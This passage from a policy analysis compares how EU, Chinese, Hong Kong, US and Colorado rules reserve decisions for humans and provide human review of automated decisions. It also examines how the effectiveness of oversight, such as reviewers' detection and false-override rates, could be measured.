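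According to recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not impose duties by themselves. The binding part of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The oversight duties in Article 14 will apply to these systems from December 2027. They require that the judge be able to disregard the output, but do not prohibit the software from proposing a verdict.

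In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) on how far judges may rely on risk scores in sentencing. A judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis. The court allowed this but held that a score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that the sentencing judge must explain the other factors that support the sentence. An appeal court can review that explanation, but it can't prove that the judge would have chosen the same sentence without seeing the score. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

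### AI agents and the user's final say

The Opinions on AI agents apply the idea of reserving decisions for a person to ordinary users. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may take by itself. Users should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

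The Opinions do not list which decisions an agent may take alone, which need a person's authorisation and which only a person may take. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans, and the Opinions do not settle any of these cases. An employer whose agent handles 400 job applications might let it sort files alone, require the recruiter to authorise interview invitations and reserve rejections for her. Another employer could let the agent send the rejections too without contradicting the Opinions.

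Even a carefully drawn boundary may protect the wrong person. In that example the recruiter is the user, so Point 6 gives her the right to know and the final say. It gives the rejected applicant neither, although the decision is about him, so he must rely on China's personal-information law. The rules on medicine and courts avoid this problem because they name a professional who owes duties to the patient or the parties.

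A user's right to make the final decision, like any power to override, is of little use once the agent has acted, for example by sending rejections, so much depends on what the agent may do without asking. The Opinions don't specify whether each action needs its own authorisation or whether an authorisation can be permanent. If the agent asks for permission 200 times a day, the user will probably grant it standing permission, and the agent will in effect make the decisions that needed the user's authorisation.

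Three government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, released the Opinions on 8 May 2026, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called them "implementation guidelines" the same day. Some commentary describes the boundaries in the Opinions as already enforceable. Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* (2026), a post by a seller of privacy software, says the Opinions took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures on human-like interaction services took effect on that date, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms, and the post attributes it to the Opinions by mistake.

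The text supports Xinhua's description. It contains no effective date, fines or enforcement procedure, and many of its points only encourage or explore something. When reporters asked how the government would implement the document, an official of the Cyberspace Administration said the three bodies would improve supporting policies and monitor progress. The Opinions are therefore soft law. A company cannot be fined merely for failing to divide its agent's decisions into the three groups, but it may face penalties under other laws for what the agent does, such as misusing personal information.

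Stricter treatment is likely to come sector by sector. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", Point 11 has the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators decide where agents may operate. Under existing laws and standards, they can also require filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls. The Opinions do not define the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects them to include finance, medical diagnosis, government approvals, courts and public security. Entertainment and office work get a lighter regime of self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. A hiring agent might be classed as office software and fall under this lighter regime.

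Point 3 offers another route to binding rules by supporting mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. Such a standard could, for example, bar a hospital's agent from ever changing a dose without a doctor.

### Security guidance for agents

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, then gave more practical advice in its security guidelines for deploying and using agents. It issued them on 1 July 2026 after a consultation from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*. The guidelines advise organisations to assess an agent's security before use, strictly control its permissions during operation and securely erase its data when they retire it, according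 to a summary by MLex (2026).

The document is a practice guide, although MLex writes that the guidelines "require" these steps. *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, from USITO, a trade group for American technology companies in China, describes the guide's purpose as helping individuals and organisations use agents securely and in line with existing law. Regulators may still refer to the guide, as they do to China's recommended standards.

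Hong Kong's privacy regulator drew on the guidelines for a checklist in its own guidance, PCPD (2026). Under the checklist, organisations should define high-risk operations in advance and manage them through the agent's security mechanisms. They should also give the agent only the minimum rights it needs and promptly revoke its rights for sensitive actions. Technical settings then enforce the decisions reserved for people. An agent without permission to delete records, for example, cannot delete them even if it is highly confident or its user is distracted.

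Unlike the mainland Opinions, PCPD also names some of the actions over which a person should keep final control, including approving the transfer of personal data to third parties, permanently deleting personal data and changing system configurations. This is meant to prevent errors and automation bias. Someone who approves a deletion on the agent's recommendation can still be subject to that bias, so the approval is most useful if she can see which records will be deleted. The guidance is not binding. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI* advises companies active on both sides of the border to start from the mainland's more prescriptive standards.

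TC260 then consulted from 29 July to 12 August on a draft about the security of interactions involving agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. These interactions matter for decisions reserved for people because one agent may pass a task to another. If the recruiter authorised the first agent to arrange interviews, it is unclear whether the second may use that authorisation to open candidates' files.

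The United States and its allies took a more cautious line in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance published through the Australian Signals Directorate. It advises companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company that followed this advice would keep agents away from most decisions worth reserving for a person. The Chinese Opinions promote agents for credit-risk control, government approvals and the courts, so the boundary between the agent's decisions and the person's matters far more there.

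### The use of force

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

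A person may exercise this judgment long before the weapon strikes. For example, a commander could send out a drone to attack any radar of a particular type within a certain area for two hours, leaving the drone to choose which radar to hit. The US government told a UN meeting in 2018 that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations. This flexibility lets a ship defend itself against twenty incoming missiles faster than any officer could approve twenty shots, but it gives outsiders almost no way to test whether the level of judgment was "appropriate".

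The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new systems before development and again before use. Certain defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it, but since the end of 2023 Congress has required it to report any change within 30 days.

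In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the contract terms for the Claude models that the company supplied. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without a person. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Anthropic's terms would have required a human decision where Directive 3000.09 does not, because the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

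Congress has come closer to reserving the decision for a person in the case of nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The act identifies both the decision and the person who makes it, but because this is a statement of policy, it has no penalty or inspection attached.

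In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still analyse radar data, estimate the number of incoming missiles and recommend a response to a president who has a few minutes to decide. The US made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

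China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines them so narrowly that the ban would affect few real systems. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it listed five characteristics: a weapon must be lethal, work without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. A drone that picks its own targets but has an abort button would fall outside this definition. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which would leave countries free to develop most of the weapons they are likely to want.

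The EU AI Act does not cover military weapons, since Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on who makes it. If an army's target-recognition software is later used by the police to identify suspects, it comes under the Act, and the company that sells it for that purpose must meet oversight requirements that did not apply before.

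## Human review after an adverse decision

A right to human review helps only the people who ask for it, whereas a rule that requires a person to make a certain kind of decision applies to every such decision. Someone refused a loan or a job has to request the review, usually after the refusal has taken effect.

In the earlier example, the lender's software approves 900 of 1,000 applications and refuses 100. Suppose 20 of the refusals and 20 of the approvals are wrong. If five typical refused applicants ask for a review, the reviewer can expect to find one wrong refusal. She will see none of the wrong approvals, because applicants don't appeal approvals, even for loans they will be unable to repay. Applicants with a good case are probably more likely to ask for a review, so she may find somewhat more of the wrong refusals, but most of the errors will remain.

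Review has an advantage over oversight during use because the applicant can supply information the software lacked. For example, an applicant can explain that they spent a two-year career gap caring for a parent, which a recruiter could not know from a ranked list. The recruiter also then has one file to consider instead of 400.

### Colorado's definition

SB 26-189 defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than the EU or Chinese rules do. In the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly requires the deployer to designate a person who has "authority to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision" and who:

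- "considers relevant, available primary evidence";
- "is trained to conduct the review";
- "does not default to the system output";
- has "access to sufficient information to understand" the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs, and the principal factors that produced it.

A clerk who can only recommend a reversal to her manager lacks the required authority. Primary evidence for a loan would include payslips and bank statements, but not the score the software derived from them. The word "available" probably means the reviewer need not look for documents that neither side has. The statute sets no hours or syllabus for training. The reviewer doesn't need source code or model weights to understand the output. The developer must give the deployer instructions for human review "where applicable".

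The definition leaves open whether the person who made the first decision may also review it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's August draft, would require, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who neither made the decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the review, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision tools could not assist in the review.

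Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights, including the right to a review, and how to use them. The statute sets no deadline for the review itself. The August draft would require an acknowledgment within 10 days and a result within 45 days of the request, with reasons specific to the evidence.

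The person may also correct wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software produced an absurd score from accurate data, human review is the only remedy under the act.

### When a company may refuse a review

A deployer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute does not define that phrase. The August draft lists seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, the deployer's size and the marginal cost of the review. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need, the draft would create a presumption that review is reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

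In one of the draft's examples, a tenant loses her lease because the software counted rule violations that the landlord had already cleared her of. The software never had a record of her being cleared, so checking it would be pointless, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

Another example is harder to reconcile with the statute. A shopper applies for a store credit card, and the software rejects his application. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that his credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, she does not have to examine the underlying evidence. But the statute defines meaningful review as one in which the reviewer considers primary evidence, and checking that the software worked comes close to defaulting to its output. The draft also has the reviewer choose the type of review partly from what the applicant wrote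 in the request. An applicant who knows to attach proof of a repaid debt therefore gets a fresh look at the case, but one who writes only "please reconsider" may get just a check of the software.

Several sectors fall partly or wholly outside the right. Insurers count as complying with the act in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance. Organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, although a hospital that uses a covered tool to decide who gets financial help must tell patients how to request human review "where applicable". Neither exemption covers decisions about jobs. Schools and universities subject to the federal student-records law may use their existing complaint procedures. Activities relating to fraud-prevention technology don't count as consequential decisions, so a bank customer whom software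 flags as a fraudster may have no right to review under the act.

The rules are not yet final, and the provisions on human review became Rule 8.7 in the interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw objects that this rule is more prescriptive than the statute, which on the Chamber's reading requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That reading omits three parts of the enacted definition: the primary evidence, the ban on defaulting and the information the reviewer must have.

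The interim draft also affects who gets a review. It presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the outcome matched it. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. An applicant whose file was carefully reviewed the first time could therefore lose the right to a second review. Crenshaw considers the presumption unfair even though companies can rebut it, because it applies to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That is a reasonable complaint about causation, but an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer agreed with the software independently or because of its output, and the company is the one that can keep the evidence.

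Other business groups, including banks, warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

### Proving that a reviewer did not default

The statute prohibits a reviewer from deferring to the software but allows her to agree with it on the evidence. If she confirms 190 of 200 refusals, that rate alone is not enough to tell which she did.

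Under the August draft, the company would have to record who the reviewer was, her authority and training, when she worked on the case, what evidence she had available and why she decided as she did. The timestamps would expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who closed a 40-page file after 50 seconds, too soon to have read it. They would reveal much less about a reviewer who kept the file open for 20 minutes, and the list of available evidence would show only what she could have read. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, asks for records of what reviewers actually considered. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would partly meet that request.

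Written reasons are better evidence of human review when they address information the software did not have, such as a letter from the applicant's previous landlord. But a language model can write plausible reasons about such a letter in seconds. The draft's ban on automated assistance might cover this use, but enforcing the ban would require detecting it.

The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This helps little because few people will complain about a review that reversed the decision against them.

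The most persuasive record would show that the reviewer wrote down her own view of the primary evidence before she saw the score. She would still know that the original decision was adverse, because that is what prompts a review. Neither the statute nor the August draft requires reviewers to work in this order. In practice, the attorney general may have to rely on the duty to keep records for three years. A company that cannot document its reviews breaches that duty even if its reviewer was conscientious. The attorney general may find it very hard to catch a company that has a deferential reviewer but keeps good records.

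### California's appeal in place of an opt-out

Morrison Foerster (2026) contrasts Colorado's rights, which arise after an adverse outcome, with California's rules, which generally let Californians opt out before software makes a significant decision. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer instead.

In California, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and know how to interpret and use the tool's output. The reviewer must consider relevant information the consumer submits, and may look at other sources. The business must explain how to appeal and make the process easy. California has no equivalent of Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output, but it also has no exception for appeals that are not commercially reasonable. A business that finds appeals too expensive must offer the opt-out, unless another exception applies.

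Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal to the opt-out, because only refused applicants have a reason to use it. Suppose software decides 10,000 applications and refuses 1,000, and one in twenty eligible people uses whichever right the business offers. An opt-out would then require 500 decisions without the software, and an appeal only 50 reviews. The choice also matters to applicants, since an opt-out keeps the software out of the decision altogether, while an appeal starts from its refusal.

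Some people get neither because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, the requirement does not apply to a tool that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform in an admission or hiring decision, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant rejected by such a tool without any human involvement may have no right to have a person review the application, though in Colorado the same applicant could ask for a review.

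### Contesting a decision in the EU

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least three rights when a solely automated decision is based on a contract or their consent: to obtain human intervention from the organisation, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. The article does not describe the person who intervenes. Under guidance that the data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. The organisation must report what it has done within one month of the request, or within three months if the case is complex.

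Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access.

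These rights depend on the "solely automated" test, so people can lose them if a clerk really makes the first decision. The EU has partly closed that gap for consumer loans. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower may obtain an explanation, give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

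Article 86 of the AI Act gives less, because it does not oblige the deployer to reconsider the case. It lets anyone significantly affected by a deployer's decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, whether or not a person took the final decision. It applies only if the affected person considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same explanation. A rejected job applicant, for example, could use the explanation to bring a discrimination claim.

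It is also unclear when the article starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements in a different chapter, which suggests that this article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company that refuses to explain a decision before then therefore has a plausible defence.

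### Suspended drivers and couriers

The EU's strongest review right belongs to people who work through digital platforms. Under the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and then request a review. The platform must answer the request in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks.

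The directive also covers decisions that software only "supported", so Uber could not have avoided it by arguing that its risk team had looked at the drivers' cases. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Few review rights extend beyond the individual complaint, but this one also requires the platform to take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system or ceasing to use it if necessary.

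Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR until the national law takes effect.

Article 22 of China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, requires providers to set up convenient channels for appeals and complaints, state a time limit for responding, and report the results. The provider chooses the time limit, and the article does not require a person to handle the appeal. Article 20 requires platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms behind orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. Guiding opinions issued in 2021 by the labour ministry and other bodies ask platforms to answer workers' appeals promptly and handle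 them fairly, but they are not legally binding.

The 2022 provisions do not support the claim, made in some accounts of these rules, that audits of delivery and ride-hailing algorithms require human override. Article 8, the closest thing to an audit requirement, requires providers to regularly review and assess their algorithms, data and results. It does not require that a person be able to cancel a penalty or reassign an order. A campaign that began in late 2024 pressed platforms to publish how they estimate delivery times, calculate fees and plan routes. A courier fined by the software for lateness can expect a way to complain, but cannot use these provisions to insist that a person decide the complaint.

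GB/T 35273-2020, a recommended Chinese national standard on personal information in general, is more explicit about human review. For automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as setting loan limits or screening interviewees, it calls for a complaint channel and manual review of the results, but it is not binding.

### A loan refused on 1 March

On 1 March 2027, a lender's software refuses a man a small personal loan because his credit record still shows a debt he has repaid. No employee looks at the application. He asks for a review as soon as he learns he can.

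| Where he lives | What he can get | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Correction of the record, and human review if commercially reasonable | Notice by 31 March; result 45 days after his request, under the August draft |
| California | The reasons for the refusal under federal law; a human appeal only if the state's rules cover his data | Reasons within 30 days of his completed application; appeal normally decided within 45 days |
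| EU | An explanation, a chance to give his view, and a review of the decision | News of the refusal without delay; a response to his request within a month under the GDPR, or three if complex |
| China | An explanation and the right to refuse the decision; manual review under the recommended standard | 30 days, under the same standard |

The protections in the California row are weak because the state exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Federal law lets the applicant dispute the debt entry with the credit bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate. But once the bureau deletes the entry, the lender has no duty to reconsider, so he has to apply again. In Colorado, the August draft would require the lender to repeat the decision with the corrected data if the applicant asked. Whether the attorney general could enforce that in March depends on the court order in the xAI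 case.

In the EU, an applicant refused credit by an automated decision can request human review under either the GDPR or the consumer credit directive. The GDPR sets a clearer deadline but does not apply if a clerk seriously considered the application. The directive still applies in that case, but it leaves the time limit for a review to national law.

The Chinese right to refuse an automated decision does little for a loan applicant whom the software has turned down, because the law does not expressly require the bank to decide again. China's 2020 measures on internet lending require banks to supplement automated approval with a manual check, but the bank sets the conditions that trigger it. The applicant's best first step may be to dispute the relevant entry in their credit record under the credit-reporting regulations, which give the credit bureau or the company that supplied the data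 20 days to check it and reply.

Timing may matter more to a rejected loan applicant than the reviewer's powers. If he needs the loan to buy a car for a job that starts on 1 April, and the Colorado lender sends notice of the refusal on 31 March, he might not get an answer to his request for review until 15 May. The August draft would suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" during the review. That could keep a tenant in her flat, but a lender can suspend a refusal only by making the loan.

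## Whether compliance can be measured and enforced

Most oversight clauses contain something an inspector can count or look up, but their most important words are usually the least precise. For example, a borrower who asks for a human review can tell whether the lender replied on time, but not how well the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. A regulator may struggle to find that out too.

| Rule | Numbers | Facts an inspector can check | Standards left open |
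|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Two people to verify a biometric match; logs kept for six months | A stop control exists; the deployer has assigned an overseer | "Effectively" overseen; "appropriate and proportionate"; "necessary" competence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | One month to respond, three if complex | People can request human intervention | How much involvement means a decision is not "solely" automated |
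| Platform Work Directive | Two weeks to answer a request for review | The platform gave written reasons | "Adequate" reasons |
| China's ethics review measures | Five committee members at a meeting; 30 days to decide; follow-up every 12 or six months | A committee approved the project | Users can "control, guide, and intervene" |
| China's human-like interaction measures | None for how fast a provider must intervene | The service has an exit control and an emergency contact | "Promptly"; "necessary measures" |
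| Memorandum M-25-21 | 30 days to report a waiver | Testing, training and an impact assessment took place | "Suitable"; "when practicable" |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 30 days to explain an adverse decision; records kept for three years | The reviewer has training and authority | "Meaningful"; "commercially reasonable" |

The numerical requirements are all procedural: how many people take part, how soon someone must reply, how often a committee repeats its review and how long an organisation keeps its records. None sets a minimum detection rate (the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects) or a maximum false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns). A lender could therefore meet every deadline that applies to it even if its reviewer never caught an error.

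The two-verifier rule in Article 14(5) comes closest to a performance requirement. Suppose each guard at the stadium would reject 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a false match gets past both of them 36% of the time (60% of 60%), so together they stop 64%. If the same lookalikes fool both guards, they stop only 40%, the same as one guard would, and the stadium still complies.

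Some checks prove more than others. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it. A training certificate shows that a recruiter attended a course, but not that she can recognise when an AI system has scored a candidate wrongly. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess their operators as well as train them, but lets each agency decide what to test and what counts as a pass.

Lawmakers had a reason to leave the rest open. The word "effectively" in the European Commission's text of Article 14 has to apply to a ranking tool, an insulin pump and a face-recognition camera, and one percentage could hardly suit all three. Courts have earlier cases to guide them when they apply vague words such as "reasonable", but there are none yet for Article 14 because its duties don't apply until December 2027.

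### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check compliance with human oversight requirements. The first is a checklist based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Its items include whether the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The second is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately.

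Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from product safety, but a company can meet every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. It is also hard to know when a checklist covers enough. An auditor could add items on the overseer's skills or the longest time she may spend on the task, then make each one more specific, with no obvious place to stop.

An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, and it can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score to a recruiter. But it needs people who know how to run user studies, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test, and a software update or a new recruiter could make last year's result useless. For an employer filling one post, a proper study might well cost more than the software.

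Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but it would miss the most worrying companies, which have perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers, because they would clearly pass the checklist. Choosing companies for testing at random, or by how much harm their systems could do, would catch such companies more often.

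They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its form of oversight was the best possible. Yet the same vagueness may keep small businesses from using AI at all if they can't afford a compliance department. Both effects seem likely, because a large company can pay lawyers to defend its choices, while a small one has to guess what the rules require.

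Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so a tester may be unable to say which rankings the recruiter should have corrected. The paper is a position paper that tests neither method, so its comparison of their costs is a judgment, though the arithmetic of oversight makes it plausible.

### When an overseer adds errors

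An experiment has to count two kinds of mistake: wrong outputs that the overseer lets through and correct outputs that she spoils. Let N be the number of yes-or-no cases and e the share that the system gets wrong. Let h be the detection rate and f the false override rate. After the overseer has finished,

final errors = N × [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

The first term counts the system's errors that she missed, and the second counts the errors she introduced. Without her there would be N × e errors, so she reduces the total only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f.

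If software processes 10,000 loan applications and is wrong in 8% of them, it makes 800 errors. A reviewer who detects 40% of those errors corrects 320 and leaves 480. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,200 correct results, she adds 276 new errors, for a total of 756. Overturning 596 results has reduced the number of errors by 44.

If a careless second reviewer overturns 596 results at random, about 48 of them will have been wrong and 548 correct, so the number of wrong results rises from 800 to about 1,300. Both reviewers overrode the software in just under 6% of cases, and both would meet a regulator's 5% minimum. The override rate alone therefore can't be used to tell whether oversight is effective. A minimum rate would also give reviewers who were short of overrides a reason to reverse correct decisions.

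Better software makes the condition harder to meet, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct results to get wrong. If the error rate falls to 2% and the first reviewer works exactly as before, she corrects 80 of 200 errors but makes 294 correct results wrong. That leaves 414 errors, about twice as many as the software would have produced alone.

That doesn't settle whether to remove her, because some errors do more harm than others. Article 14(2) aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not the number of mistakes. If the 80 errors she corrects are wrongful refusals that would have cost people their homes, and the 294 she introduces are small loans to people who repay late, keeping her may be worthwhile. The harm she prevents equals the harm she causes when a corrected error is about 3.7 times as harmful as a new one. Lawmakers who want a numeric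 standard would have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, or let someone else decide.

The rates are also hard to measure precisely. If a tester plants 50 wrong outputs and the reviewer catches 20, her measured detection rate is 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 54%. The false override rate has to be measured more precisely, because it applies to the correct outputs, which are far more numerous. In the first example, the reviewer stops being useful once that rate passes about 3.5%. Measuring it to within half a percentage point takes roughly 4,500 correct outputs. At 15 minutes a file, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. A large bank could spread the work over many reviewers and measure their average rate, but a small employer could not.

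### The European standard on oversight

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, which are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the two bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the others.

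The draft European standard covering human oversight was split into three this year. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a note from a German technical association, still described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now covers only logging in Part 1, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, shows transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. Older commentary that cites prEN 18229-1 for oversight is therefore out of date.

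DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English text of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Judging by its contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems more practical than Article 14. It has clauses on the time available for a person to react, on what to do when people cannot technically intervene in real time, and on overload. It treats retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring separately. It also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state.

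Two headings in the contents list bear directly on measurement. One covers testing for automation bias, which the Act does not mention. It follows a clause on awareness of that bias, which the Act already requires. The other covers the independence of the people who check biometric matches, which determined whether the stadium's figure was 64% or 40%. The contents list does not show a pass mark, but a required test would still produce results that a regulator could ask to see.

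The standard will help the company that makes the ranking tool more than the employer that buys it. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's scope as primarily organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which fits the maker much better than the employer. A provider that follows the finished standard could be presumed to comply with Article 14, but the employer would still have to show by other means that its recruiter has the "necessary" competence and support under Article 26.

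A published standard will create the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. The Commission has also been drafting contingency guidelines in case standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Companies could learn from these guidelines how the Commission reads Article 14, but following them would not create the presumption.

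A separate international document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025), was open for comment as a draft until February 2026 and was still in development in July. It extends an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and ISO/IEC intends it for every type of organisation, which would include employers as well as software makers. An employer could use this guidance to plan oversight, but doing so would not give it a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

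### Planted errors

Spain has gone furthest in describing a test of human oversight. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its guide to Article 14 that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses how people respond. In the guide's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

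This would measure the detection rate directly, since the tester knows which outputs are wrong. If the test also records what the doctor does with the correct doses, it measures the false override rate too. But the guide gives no pass mark, so a deployer whose doctors caught two of ten planted errors would have to decide whether that was good enough. The guide is also not legally binding.

AESIA's list of documents to keep says the provider should keep manuals describing the forced-error function, but it doesn't include the results. AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. From those records alone, an inspector could calculate only the override rate, which was the same for the careful reviewer and the random one.

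The agency would confine forced errors to test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real mistake. That is sensible for insulin, but the doctor probably knows she is being tested and may read more carefully than usual. Airports avoid this problem by testing screeners during routine work. For more than two decades, screening software has inserted images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, recorded whether the screener noticed, and then told her that the weapon was not real.

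An employer could borrow the idea by planting fictitious applicants instead of giving real applicants false scores. No real person would then lose a job if the recruiter overlooked an excellent candidate planted as a test. The employer would have to keep the fictitious applicants from taking real applicants' places on the shortlist, and a recruiter who recognised them would soon learn to treat them differently.

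The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. The Supervisor questions common assumptions, such as the belief that adding a person to a process will by itself prevent harm, and recommends organisational and technical measures. The paper is useful for designing oversight but, like the Spanish guide, sets no minimum score for overseers.

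### Chinese standards set rates for models

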